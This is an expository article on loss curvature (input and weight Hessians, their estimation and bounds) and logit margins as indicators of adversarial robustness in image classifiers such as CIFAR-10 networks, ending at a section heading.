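# Loss curvature and prediction margin as measures of robustness in deep networks

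## Logits, loss, margin and adversarial perturbations

Researchers use loss curvature and prediction margin to judge how easily a small change to a trained neural network's input could change its decision. Curvature measures how sharply the network's error bends around a given point. The prediction margin is the gap in score between the winning class and the runner-up. Both take much less computation than a thorough search for a damaging change, and both are widely seen as signs of robustness. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, especially those trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

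### From image to loss

A digital image is a list of numbers. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, which programmers usually rescale to lie between 0 and 1. A classifier passes the list through layers of arithmetic, whose adjustable constants are the *weights*, and outputs one raw score, called a *logit*, for each class. Suppose a network with only three classes is given a photograph of a panda and outputs logits of 5 for panda, 3 for wombat and 0 for ostrich. Its prediction is panda, the class with the largest logit.

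The *softmax* function turns logits into probabilities. It raises $e$ to the power of each logit $z_k$ and divides by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

For the panda photograph, this gives about 88% for panda, 12% for wombat and 0.6% for ostrich. Only the gaps between logits matter, so 105, 103 and 100 would give the same probabilities. The largest probability, here 88%, is the network's *confidence*.

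The *cross-entropy loss* is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The loss is 0.13 if the animal is a panda and 2.13 if it is a wombat. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over the training images. The loss never reaches zero, because no finite set of logits gives a probability of exactly 1.

### Adversarial perturbations and the input margin

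In an example from the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a network classifies a picture of a panda as a wombat after an almost imperceptible amount of noise is added. A human sees no difference. The added noise is an *adversarial perturbation* and the altered picture is an *adversarial example*, a term that Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. In their experiments on handwritten digits, adversarial perturbations were far more damaging than random noise. Perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left about half of the digits correctly classified, even though it made them hardly readable.

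The size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. Its $\ell_2$ size is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. Its $\ell_\infty$ size is the largest change to any single value. A common limit for CIFAR-10 is an $\ell_\infty$ size of 8/255, or eight steps on the 255-step scale of an ordinary image file. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 values in an image by this much has an $\ell_2$ size of about 1.74, well over the limit of 0.5 that is common for $\ell_2$ tests on the same images. A claim of robustness is therefore hard to interpret unless it states both the norm and the size limit.

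Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained how invisible changes to an image can add up. If a score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, an attacker who may change every value by $\varepsilon$ can match the sign of each change to the sign of its weight. This raises the score by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average magnitude of the weights. If every weight has magnitude 0.01 and $\varepsilon$ is 8/255, the score for a CIFAR-10 image can rise by 0.96. Changes with random signs would mostly cancel, typically shifting the score by less than 0.02. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

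The *input margin* is the distance from an image to the nearest point at which the prediction changes. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, write it as

$$d_{\text{in}}(x) = \inf\{\,\|\delta\| : \hat y(x+\delta) \neq \hat y(x)\,\}$$

where $\hat y(x)$ is the predicted class and $\|\delta\|$ the size of the perturbation in the chosen norm. No correct label enters the definition, so a network can be wrong about an image and still have a large input margin there. Nor does the input margin cover every kind of fragility. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns that a guarantee of robustness may rest on a threat model (a statement of what the attacker may do) that natural changes in the data do not fit. Fog on a lens is not a worst-case perturbation of size 8/255.

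### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

Researchers usually summarize robustness over a whole test set with *robust accuracy*, the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within a given perturbation size. Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, the list of slopes that gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The fast gradient sign method takes one step of size $\varepsilon$ along the signs of those slopes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and moves back into the permitted range whenever it leaves.

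*Adversarial training* uses the same attacks as teaching material. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one optimisation inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big(\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big)$$

The inner maximization searches the permitted set $S$ for the perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss $L$ most. The outer minimization adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the perturbed images.

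Adversarial training greatly improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues report that a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, reached 94.9% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images after ordinary training and 0.0% under a 20-step PGD attack of size 8/255. After adversarial training, the figures were 79.4% and 43.7%. Later models have done much better. Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) surveyed the models on the public leaderboard RobustBench, with entries up to 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at the same perturbation size had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks. Across 98 models, the averages were 87.5% clean and 53.4% robust, and clean accuracy was 7.6 points lower than for ordinary networks of the same or a similar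 architecture.

All such figures are only as reliable as the attack used to obtain them. In *gradient masking*, a model resists gradient-based attacks because its gradients are uninformative, even though adversarial examples exist nearby. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) gives the example of a saturated softmax, which can drive loss and gradients numerically to zero. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine defences from a single conference depended on gradient masking. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

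### Why the exact input margin is out of reach

If an attack succeeds at distance $d$, the input margin is at most $d$. A failed attack does not prove that the margin is larger than $d$, since a better attack might succeed. Proving that requires checking every point in the surrounding region. Many networks consist largely of ReLU units, which pass positive values on unchanged and replace negative values with zero. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is linear and easy to analyse, but $n$ units allow up to $2^n$ patterns. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method has a running time that stays manageable in the worst case as the network grows.

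Some networks can be verified exactly even though the problem is hard in the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved useful facts about aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each, which have $2^{300}$ possible on/off patterns, because their solver could ignore many of the units. Image networks are far larger. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) had to train a digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden units to find adversarial examples that were provably the closest possible. Approximation can be hard too. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, for perturbations measured by the sum of absolute changes, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of about $\ln n$ of the true value unless P = NP. Verification tools have improved since, but there is still a choice, described in *Improving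 Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), between a loose bound and a complete check that requires more computation.

Ngnawé and colleagues point out that even the approximate method of running a strong attack on every new image is too slow for a system that must act in real time. Indicators that need only a few passes through the network are therefore appealing.

### Gradient, Hessian and two kinds of curvature

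Take an imaginary loss that depends on just two pixel values, $a$ and $b$:

$$L(a,b) = 2a^2 + 3ab + 2b^2$$

Its *gradient*, the list of first derivatives, is $(4a+3b,\; 3a+4b)$. Its *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how the gradient itself changes from place to place:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

A small step $r$ changes the loss by approximately $g^\top r + \tfrac12 r^\top H r$, where $g$ is the gradient and $H$ is the Hessian. At the point $(0,0)$ the gradient is zero, so only the second term remains. An *eigenvector* of $H$ is a direction that multiplication by $H$ only rescales, possibly reversing it, and the *eigenvalue* is the scaling factor. Here the direction in which both pixels brighten together has eigenvalue 7, and the direction in which one brightens while the other darkens has eigenvalue 1. A step of length 1 raises the loss by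 3.5 in the first direction and by 0.5 in the second.

A large positive eigenvalue thus means that the slope steepens quickly in some direction, so a modest step that way can raise the loss far more than the gradient at the starting point would suggest. When all eigenvalues are close to zero, the loss is locally almost a plane, though that plane can still be steep. To summarize the matrix in one number, researchers use the top eigenvalue (7 here), the trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues (8), or the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of their squares (about 7.1). For real networks the matrix is usually too large to write out, so researchers have to estimate these numbers.

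The loss depends on both the image and the weights, so it has a Hessian with respect to each. The input Hessian describes how the loss curves as the image changes, and its size is the *input curvature*. The weight Hessian describes how the loss curves as the weights change, and its size is the *sharpness*. A network with low sharpness is *flat*. Input curvature and sharpness can differ greatly even in a model with one input $x$, one weight $w$ and the logit $wx$. If $c$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the logit, the input curvature is $w^2c$ and the sharpness is $x^2c$. With $w = 10$ and $x = 0.1$, the logit is 1 and the input curvature is ten thousand times the sharpness. Swapping the two values makes the sharpness ten thousand times the input curvature, with the same logit and the same loss.

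The literature often fails to distinguish curvature with respect to the inputs from curvature with respect to the weights, partly because both are called curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues stress that they mean the Hessian with respect to the inputs, which is a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix for a CIFAR-10 image. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026), Morosini, Gjika and colleagues use the term for curvature with respect to the weights, or sharpness. An adversarial perturbation changes the image but not the weights, so a finding about sharpness needs further argument to connect it to robustness.

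### Three margins in the logits

The word "margin" also has more than one meaning. The *predicted margin* is the largest logit minus the second largest. For the logits 5, 3 and 0 it is 2, whatever the animal is. The *true margin* is the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit. It is also 2 if the animal is a panda, but if the animal is a wombat it is 3 − 5 = −2. A negative true margin means the prediction is wrong. Ngnawé and colleagues use "logit margin" to mean the predicted margin, which can be computed for any image, while Morosini and colleagues use the true margin, which requires a label.

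The *robust margin* is the smallest true margin found anywhere within a given distance $\varepsilon$ of the image:

$$m_\varepsilon(x,y) = \inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\Big(z_y(x+\delta) - \max_{j\neq y} z_j(x+\delta)\Big)$$

Suppose the worst perturbation within 8/255 changes the panda's logits to 3.5, 4 and 0. The true margin of the original picture is 2, but the robust margin is −0.5, so an adversarial example exists within the limit. If the robust margin is positive, no such example exists. Computing the robust margin exactly is therefore as hard as verification, and in practice an attack gives only an upper bound.

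Predicted, true and robust margins are measured in logits, while the input margin is a distance between images. Converting between the two requires a bound on how fast the logits can change with the input, known as a Lipschitz bound.

### Calibration

A large predicted margin usually goes with high confidence, but that confidence can be misplaced. A network is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80 of 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8 should be correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives this example and compares a 5-layer network with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, the 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10. The 5-layer network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

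The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). One sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and computes, for each bin $B_m$, the accuracy and the average confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose 60 of 100 predictions fall in a bin with average confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.85, and the other 40 fall in a bin where both are 0.70. The expected calibration error (ECE) is then 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. ECE is usually averaged over unperturbed images, whereas robustness depends on the worst point near each image, so a network could have an ECE of zero and still have an adversarial example near every test image.

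### The two claims

Some researchers treat low curvature as a sign of robustness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues make a stronger claim about input curvature. Adversarial training makes the loss less curved around the data, and they hold that this reduced curvature makes the network robust, rather than being a by-product. Their view is in tension with the older account of Goodfellow and colleagues, who attributed adversarial examples to networks being too linear.

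The claim about margin is that a large lead for the winning logit is a sign that the decision is hard to overturn. Ngnawé and colleagues defend this claim for adversarially trained networks, but they say the predicted margin can reliably identify fragile decisions only if the network ranks images in the same order by predicted margin as by input margin.

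## How the curvature of the loss is computed

The Hessian of the loss with respect to one CIFAR-10 image has 3,072² entries, or about 9.4 million. They take up only about 38 megabytes in single precision, but computing them is slow because it takes one backpropagation per input value, as Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*. Backpropagation, or a *backward pass*, computes the gradient by working from the loss back through the layers, and the computation needed for curvature is usually measured in these passes. The 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would need about 31 million passes. The Hessian with respect to the weights is far larger. For a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, it has about 120 trillion entries and takes up nearly 500 terabytes.

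Researchers don't need to write out the full Hessian, because the estimators below use only its product with a chosen vector, which takes little compute to calculate.

### Hessian-vector products

Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss and $v$ any fixed vector of the same length. Then $g^\top v$ is a single number, and since $v$ does not change with the input, differentiating that number gives

$$\nabla (g^\top v) = Hv$$

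The two-pixel loss $2a^2 + 3ab + 2b^2$ has gradient $g = (4a+3b,\; 3a+4b)$. For $v = (1,2)$, $g^\top v$ is $10a + 11b$, whose gradient is $(10, 11)$. Multiplying the Hessian, which has rows $(4,3)$ and $(3,4)$, by $v$ gives the same result.

Pearlmutter (1994), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, showed that the product of the Hessian and a vector $v$ can be computed exactly, with about as much computation as the gradient. He defined an operator that measures how a quantity changes as the weights move in the direction $v$, and applied it to every line of the backpropagation procedure. For example, a line that multiplies a weight $w$ by a signal $y$ becomes $w$ times the change in $y$ plus the change in $w$ times $y$. Differentiating $g^\top v$, a method he credits to work by Werbos in 1988, gives the same result.

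One backward pass yields the gradient and a second yields $Hv$. If the program keeps the first pass in memory, each further vector at the same point takes one more pass, so $n$ products take $n+1$ passes. The second kind of pass takes somewhat more computation than an ordinary one because it also runs back through the gradient computation. In *How to compute Hessian-vector products?*, Dagréou, Ablin and colleagues report that computing $Hv$ takes the same order of magnitude of computation as a gradient, and explain how to do it in JAX and PyTorch, two standard neural network frameworks.

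The *finite-difference* version avoids differentiating twice. It compares the gradients at two nearby points:

$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla L(x+hv) - \nabla L(x)}{h}$$

Each vector again requires one extra backward pass. The formula is exact for the two-pixel loss at any step size $h$, because the gradient of a quadratic is linear. For a real network, rounding error affects the result when $h$ is tiny, and higher-order derivatives of the loss affect it when $h$ is large. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues deliberately keep $h$ finite, because an attacker moves the input a finite distance and the curvature at a single point may be irrelevant over that distance.

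For curvature with respect to the weights, the loss is an average over the training images, so each Hessian-vector product needs a pass over all of them. Researchers often use a sample instead. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) used half of the source data for one benchmark and 10% for another to save computation.

### Power iteration and the top eigenvalue

Any starting vector is a mixture of the Hessian's eigenvectors. Each multiplication by $H$ stretches every component by its own eigenvalue, so the component with the largest eigenvalue comes to dominate. *Power iteration* repeats the multiplication and rescales the vector each time:

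```
v = random vector, divided by its length
repeat
    w = H v                   # one Hessian-vector product
    estimate = v · w
    v = w / length(w)
until estimate has almost stopped changing
return estimate, v
```

The inputs are a way to compute $Hv$, a random vector and a tolerance. The output is one eigenvalue with its eigenvector. For the two-pixel Hessian, starting from $(1,0)$, the first three rounds are:

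| Round | $v$ | $Hv$ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (4, 3) | 4 |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.6) | (5, 4.8) | 6.88 |
| 3 | (0.721, 0.693) | (4.963, 4.934) | 6.9975 |

The true value is 7, and $v$ is approaching the direction in which both pixels brighten together. The estimate converges this quickly because the other eigenvalue is only 1. Each round divides the error by roughly the square of the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the second largest, which is 49 here. With eigenvalues of 10 and 9.9, the error would shrink by only about 2% per round.

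Power iteration finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, which may be negative. If the eigenvalues are 7 and −9, it returns −9. Running it again on $H + 9I$, whose eigenvalues are 16 and 0, gives 16, and subtracting 9 recovers the 7. The sign matters for robustness because an attacker wants to raise the loss, and a large negative eigenvalue marks a direction in which the loss bends downwards.

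### Lanczos and the whole spectrum

Unlike power iteration, which uses only the latest vector, the *Lanczos algorithm* uses all the vectors computed so far. At each step it multiplies the newest vector by $H$, removes the parts of the result that lie along that vector and the one before it, and rescales what remains. After $q$ steps, the coefficients form a small $q$ by $q$ matrix $T$, which has non-zero entries only on the diagonal and directly beside it. The eigenvalues of $T$ approximate some of those of $H$, usually the extreme ones first.

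For the two-pixel Hessian $H$, the calculation again starts from $(1,0)$. Multiplying this vector by $H$ gives $(4,3)$. The component along $(1,0)$ is 4, and the remainder, $(0,3)$, has length 3 and points along $(0,1)$. Multiplying $(0,1)$ by $H$ gives $(3,4)$, whose component along $(0,1)$ is 4. So $T$ has 4s on the diagonal and 3s off it. After two products, its eigenvalues are 7 and 1, exactly those of $H$.

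The same procedure can estimate the *spectral density*, in effect a smoothed histogram of all the eigenvalues. *PyHessian* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) describes the steps. One runs Lanczos from a random vector, computes the eigenvalues of $T$, and weights each by the square of the first entry of its eigenvector. One then plots a narrow bell curve centered at each eigenvalue, with area equal to its weight. In the two-pixel example both weights are one half, which is correct. A start along $(1,1)$ would have put all the weight on 7, so one averages over several random starts.

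Running a hundred Lanczos steps from each of ten starting vectors requires 1,000 Hessian-vector products. That is a lot of computation when each product covers a large training set, but far less than the 11 million products needed to compute every column of the Hessian. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019) presents the method for networks with more than ten million parameters. *Stochastic trace estimation for parameter-dependent matrices applied to spectral density approximation* (2025) introduces an alternative based on Chebyshev polynomials and uses it to follow the spectrum through training, though on a network with only 6,782 parameters.

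### Trace and Frobenius norm from random vectors

The trace does not require any eigenvalues. *Hutchinson's estimator* draws a random vector $v$ whose entries are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, computes $v^\top H v$ and averages over many draws:

$$\operatorname{tr}(H) = \mathbb{E}\left[v^\top H v\right]$$

The diagonal entries of $H$ always contribute in full, since $(\pm1)^2 = 1$. The off-diagonal entries are multiplied by random signs, so their contributions average to zero. For the two-pixel Hessian, $v = (1,1)$ gives 14 and $v = (1,-1)$ gives 2. Their average is 8, the true trace. Each draw requires one Hessian-vector product, and the typical random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws.

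The Frobenius norm comes from the same products. If the entries of $v$ are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of $vv^\top$ is the identity matrix, and so

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Hv\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\left[v^\top H^2 v\right] = \operatorname{tr}(H^2) = \|H\|_F^2$$

The *Curvature Propagation Appendix* contains a short proof along these lines and notes that any distribution of $v$ with the same average of $vv^\top$ works, including random signs. For example, the squared length of $Hv$ is 98 with $v = (1,1)$ and 2 with $v = (1,-1)$. The average is 50, which is the sum of the squared eigenvalues, 49 and 1. The appendix also calls finite differences unreliable and recommends exact products instead.

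The average is an unbiased estimate of the squared norm, but its square root is a biased estimate of the norm. Taking square roots before averaging gives 9.90 and 1.41, which average 5.66, while the true norm is 7.07. A study that draws one vector per image and averages the lengths will therefore underestimate the curvature.

### The Gauss-Newton matrix and the remainder

Curvature of the loss has two sources, the softmax with cross-entropy at the end and the network that produces the logits. The chain rule separates them. Write the loss as $\ell(z(x))$, where $z$ is the list of logits. The gradient is

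$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = \sum_k \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k}\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}$$

Both factors in each term depend on $x$, so differentiating again produces two sums:

$$H = J^\top A J + \sum_k \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k}\,\nabla^2 z_k$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the inputs, and $A$ is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the logits. The first term, $J^\top A J$, is the *Gauss-Newton matrix*. The second term, the remainder, contains the curvature of the network itself through the second derivatives $\nabla^2 z_k$. The Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights splits the same way, with $J$ and $\nabla^2 z_k$ taken with respect to the weights.

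Cross-entropy makes the pieces explicit. The loss is $\ln \sum_j e^{z_j} - z_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. Its first derivative with respect to $z_k$ is $p_k - 1$ for the correct class and $p_k$ for every other. Differentiating once more, the label drops out:

$$A = \operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^\top$$

The matrix $A$ has $p_k(1-p_k)$ on the diagonal and $-p_kp_j$ elsewhere. For any vector $u$, $u^\top A u$ is the variance of $u_k$ when class $k$ is drawn with probability $p_k$. A variance cannot be negative, so the Gauss-Newton matrix has no negative eigenvalues, and any negative curvature in the loss must come from the remainder. As the probability of the correct class approaches 1, the coefficients in the remainder approach zero, so the remainder shrinks.

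The logits of a ReLU network are piecewise linear in the image, so $\nabla^2 z_k$ is zero everywhere except at the kinks, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note. An exact Hessian-vector product with respect to the image therefore returns only the Gauss-Newton part. A finite difference that steps across a kink also includes some of the change in slope there. The rows of $A$ sum to zero, so with ten classes $A$ has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues, and the exact input Hessian also has at most nine, out of 3,072.

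The remainder does not disappear in the same way for the weights. Even the network $z = w_2w_1x$, which has no ReLU, has the second derivative $\partial^2 z/\partial w_1 \partial w_2 = x$. The remainder disappears only within a single layer whose weights enter the logits linearly.

### The exact Hessian of the last layer

The last layer of most classifiers is such a layer. It takes a vector of features $\mathbf{h}$ (in bold, to keep it apart from the step size $h$) and multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$, so that $z_k = \sum_j W_{kj}h_j$. The logits are linear in $W$, the remainder is zero, and the Gauss-Newton matrix is the exact Hessian. The slope of $z_k$ with respect to $W_{ki}$ is $h_i$, which gives

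$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial W_{ki}\,\partial W_{lj}} = A_{kl}\,h_ih_j \qquad\text{or}\qquad H_W = \left(\operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right) \otimes \mathbf{h}\mathbf{h}^\top$$

if one lists the weights row by row. The symbol $\otimes$ is the *Kronecker product*, which replaces each entry of the first matrix by that entry times the whole second matrix.

Take two classes with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 and features $\mathbf{h} = (1,2)$. Every entry of $A$ is then 0.16 or −0.16, and

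$$H_W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.16 & -0.16 \\ -0.16 & 0.16 \end{pmatrix} \otimes \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.16 & 0.32 & -0.16 & -0.32 \\ 0.32 & 0.64 & -0.32 & -0.64 \\ -0.16 & -0.32 & 0.16 & 0.32 \\ -0.32 & -0.64 & 0.32 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of a Kronecker product are the products of the eigenvalues of its factors. The first factor has eigenvalues 0.32 and 0, and the second has 5 and 0, so $H_W$ has one eigenvalue of 1.6 and three of zero. The top eigenvalue, the trace and the Frobenius norm are all 1.6. In general, the top eigenvalue is the squared length of $\mathbf{h}$ times the top eigenvalue of $A$, and the trace is the squared length of $\mathbf{h}$ times $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$. Computing these quantities requires only a single forward pass, without random vectors or iteration.

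The formula covers one image, and the Hessian over a dataset is the average of the per-image Hessians. Its trace is the average of the per-image traces, but its top eigenvalue is usually smaller than the average of the per-image top eigenvalues, because the images do not share one direction of greatest curvature. The top eigenvalue of the last-layer Hessian is a lower bound on that of the full weight Hessian, because restricting a symmetric matrix to some of its rows and the same columns cannot raise its top eigenvalue. A large last-layer value therefore means that the network is sharp, but a network with a small last-layer value may still be sharp.

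The sharpness of a classifier depends on how many logits are used to write it. Omae, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss*, use a single logit for two classes, as is common. The last-layer Hessian is then $p(1-p)\,\mathbf{h}\mathbf{h}^\top$, and its top eigenvalue in the example is 0.8. This is half the sharpness of the two-logit version, although the probabilities and the loss are identical.

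### Which summary for which purpose

An attacker chooses the direction of a perturbation, so studies of the smallest damaging change mostly report the top eigenvalue. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use this eigenvalue in their robustness bounds. They also plot the *curvature profile*, which is all 3,072 eigenvalues, sorted and averaged over 100 test images, and find that only a few are large.

For curvature with respect to the weights, Yao and colleagues warn that a handful of top eigenvalues may not represent a loss surface with millions of dimensions, so they also compute the trace and the spectral density. They used all three to test the common belief that batch normalization, a layer that rescales the signals inside a network, smooths the loss. On CIFAR-10, removing it led to sharper solutions in residual networks of 32 and 38 layers but a flatter one in a 20-layer network.

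The trace can be zero even where the loss is curved, because positive and negative eigenvalues cancel, as 5 and −5 do. For this reason, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023) use $\operatorname{tr}(H^2)$, the squared Frobenius norm, in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*. They compute it for each training image by finite differences with random signs and average it over training. When they gave 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels, a randomly chosen mislabelled image had higher curvature than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one about 97% of the time. Input curvature on training images thus depends partly on whether the label fits the picture, which is a reason to measure robustness on test images. The Frobenius norm is also a convenient penalty during training (*curvature regularization*) because a few random vectors are enough to estimate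 it.

All of these numbers depend on units. Expressing pixels on a scale from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides every eigenvalue of the input Hessian by 65,025. They also grow with the loss itself. If one doubles the loss function, its Hessian doubles, though the network's decisions stay the same. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, therefore divide by the length of the gradient:

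$$C(x) = \frac{\|\nabla^2 L(x)\|_2}{\|\nabla L(x)\|_2 + \varepsilon}$$

The numerator is the largest eigenvalue in absolute value, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This *normalized curvature* measures how quickly the gradient changes relative to its own size. The four networks compared below on the CIFAR-100 test images are versions of a ResNet-18 that replace ReLU with a smooth approximation so that the second derivatives exist. All four had a clean accuracy of about 77%.

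| Training method | Gradient norm | Hessian norm | Normalized curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 6,062 | 271 |
| Low-curvature architecture | 22.0 | 1,144 | 69.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 777 | 89.5 |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 501 | 63.8 |

The network trained with a gradient penalty has a lower Hessian norm than the low-curvature architecture but a higher normalized curvature. The penalty reduced the Hessian norm by almost 90%, even though it does not act on the Hessian directly. Srinivas and colleagues conjecture that the Gauss-Newton decomposition of the Hessian partly explains this drop, because the gradients of the logits appear twice in the first term.

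They also found that gradient and Hessian norms were more than ten times as large on test images as on training images. For the standard network, normalized curvature differed by only 2.5% between the two sets. A raw curvature figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which images it was measured on. Normalized curvature is an incomplete measure of robustness, however, because it leaves out the steepness of the loss, and a steeper loss also helps an attacker. Relative sharpness, another normalized measure, multiplies the Hessian trace for one layer by the squared norm of that layer's weights, so rescaling the weights between layers does not change it.

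PyHessian, an open-source library by Yao and colleagues, computes the top eigenvalues, trace and spectral density of the Hessian with respect to the weights, and can spread the work over several machines. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* is a recent work that uses it. A newer PyTorch library, curvlinops, comes from *Position* (2025), which argues that software should present curvature matrices as *linear operators*, objects that a user can multiply by a vector without knowing how the product is computed. The same Lanczos or trace routine can then run on the exact Hessian or on a faster approximation to it. A few lines of JAX or PyTorch can compute input curvature by differentiating with respect to the image.

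### Closed-form bounds instead of estimates

An estimate describes one network at one point and offers no explanation of why the curvature is high or low. Some recent work derives formulas instead. Omae and colleagues start from an inequality that bounds the top eigenvalue of any symmetric $D$ by $D$ matrix:

$$\lambda_1 \le \mu + \sqrt{D-1}\,\sigma, \qquad \mu = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(H)}{D}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(H^2)}{D} - \mu^2$$

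Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eigenvalues. For the two-pixel Hessian, $\mu$ is 4 and $\sigma$ is 3, so the bound is 7, which is exact. The bound is also exact when one eigenvalue is positive and the rest are zero, as in the last-layer example. It becomes loose when many eigenvalues are large. If 100 out of 10,000 eigenvalues equal 1 and the rest are zero, the bound is about 10.

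Omae and colleagues work out both traces for a network with one hidden layer, a smooth activation and two classes. The resulting formula depends on the weights, the number of hidden units and the similarity between training examples. In tests on networks with three hidden units and a 13 by 13 Hessian, the bound stayed close to the numerically computed top eigenvalue. Of 353 trained solutions, the 36 with the highest bounds had a lower median test score and more variable results. Large datasets would require a lot of computation because the formula contains a term for every pair of training examples, which means 2.5 billion terms for CIFAR-10. One could instead estimate the two traces with random vectors, but the result would no longer be a guaranteed upper bound.

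Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, study networks of any width and depth, but without activations and trained with squared error instead of cross-entropy. For two layers and uncorrelated input features of equal variance, the top eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton matrix is proportional to the sum of the squared top singular values of the two weight matrices. The top singular value of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For example, if each layer has one weight and the output is $w_2w_1x$ with $x = 1$, $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 1$, the slopes with respect to $w_1$ and $w_2$ are 1 and 2, so the top eigenvalue is $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$. An earlier analysis gave the larger of the two squares, which is 4 here. Singh and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the earlier analysis's assumption that the layers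 do not interact.

For input curvature, the bounds work layer by layer. If $f$ is a chain of two one-dimensional functions, $f_2(f_1(x))$, then

$$\frac{f''}{f'} = \frac{f_2''}{f_2'}\,f_1' + \frac{f_1''}{f_1'}$$

so the normalized curvature of the whole is at most the curvature of each part, weighted by the slope of whatever comes before it. Srinivas and colleagues extend this to real layers and obtain a limit that holds for every possible image, which no amount of sampling can provide. Dombrowski and colleagues prove a related bound on the Hessian of the winning output, in terms of the sizes of the weights and the smoothness of the activation. Both bounds multiply terms across layers and can grow very quickly with depth. Srinivas and colleagues did not minimize theirs directly for this reason, and penalized a sum of the layers' contributions instead. A training epoch took them about 160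 seconds, against 100 for standard training and 500 for adversarial training.

These formulas are more useful for understanding what drives curvature than for predicting its value for a particular image classifier. Singh and colleagues tested one of the formulas' predictions, that sharpness rises with the share of training examples in the largest class, while dropping the formulas' assumptions one at a time. The prediction held with a standard random initialization and roughly held with a non-linear activation, but failed when they replaced features of equal variance with raw images.

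## Why curvature estimates are numerically unstable

Two researchers can measure the curvature of the same network at the same image and get very different numbers. Some of the difference is numerical error, such as rounding or stopping an iterative method too early. The rest arises because they use "curvature" for different quantities, such as the curvature at a point and the average curvature over a short distance.

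### Kinks in ReLU networks

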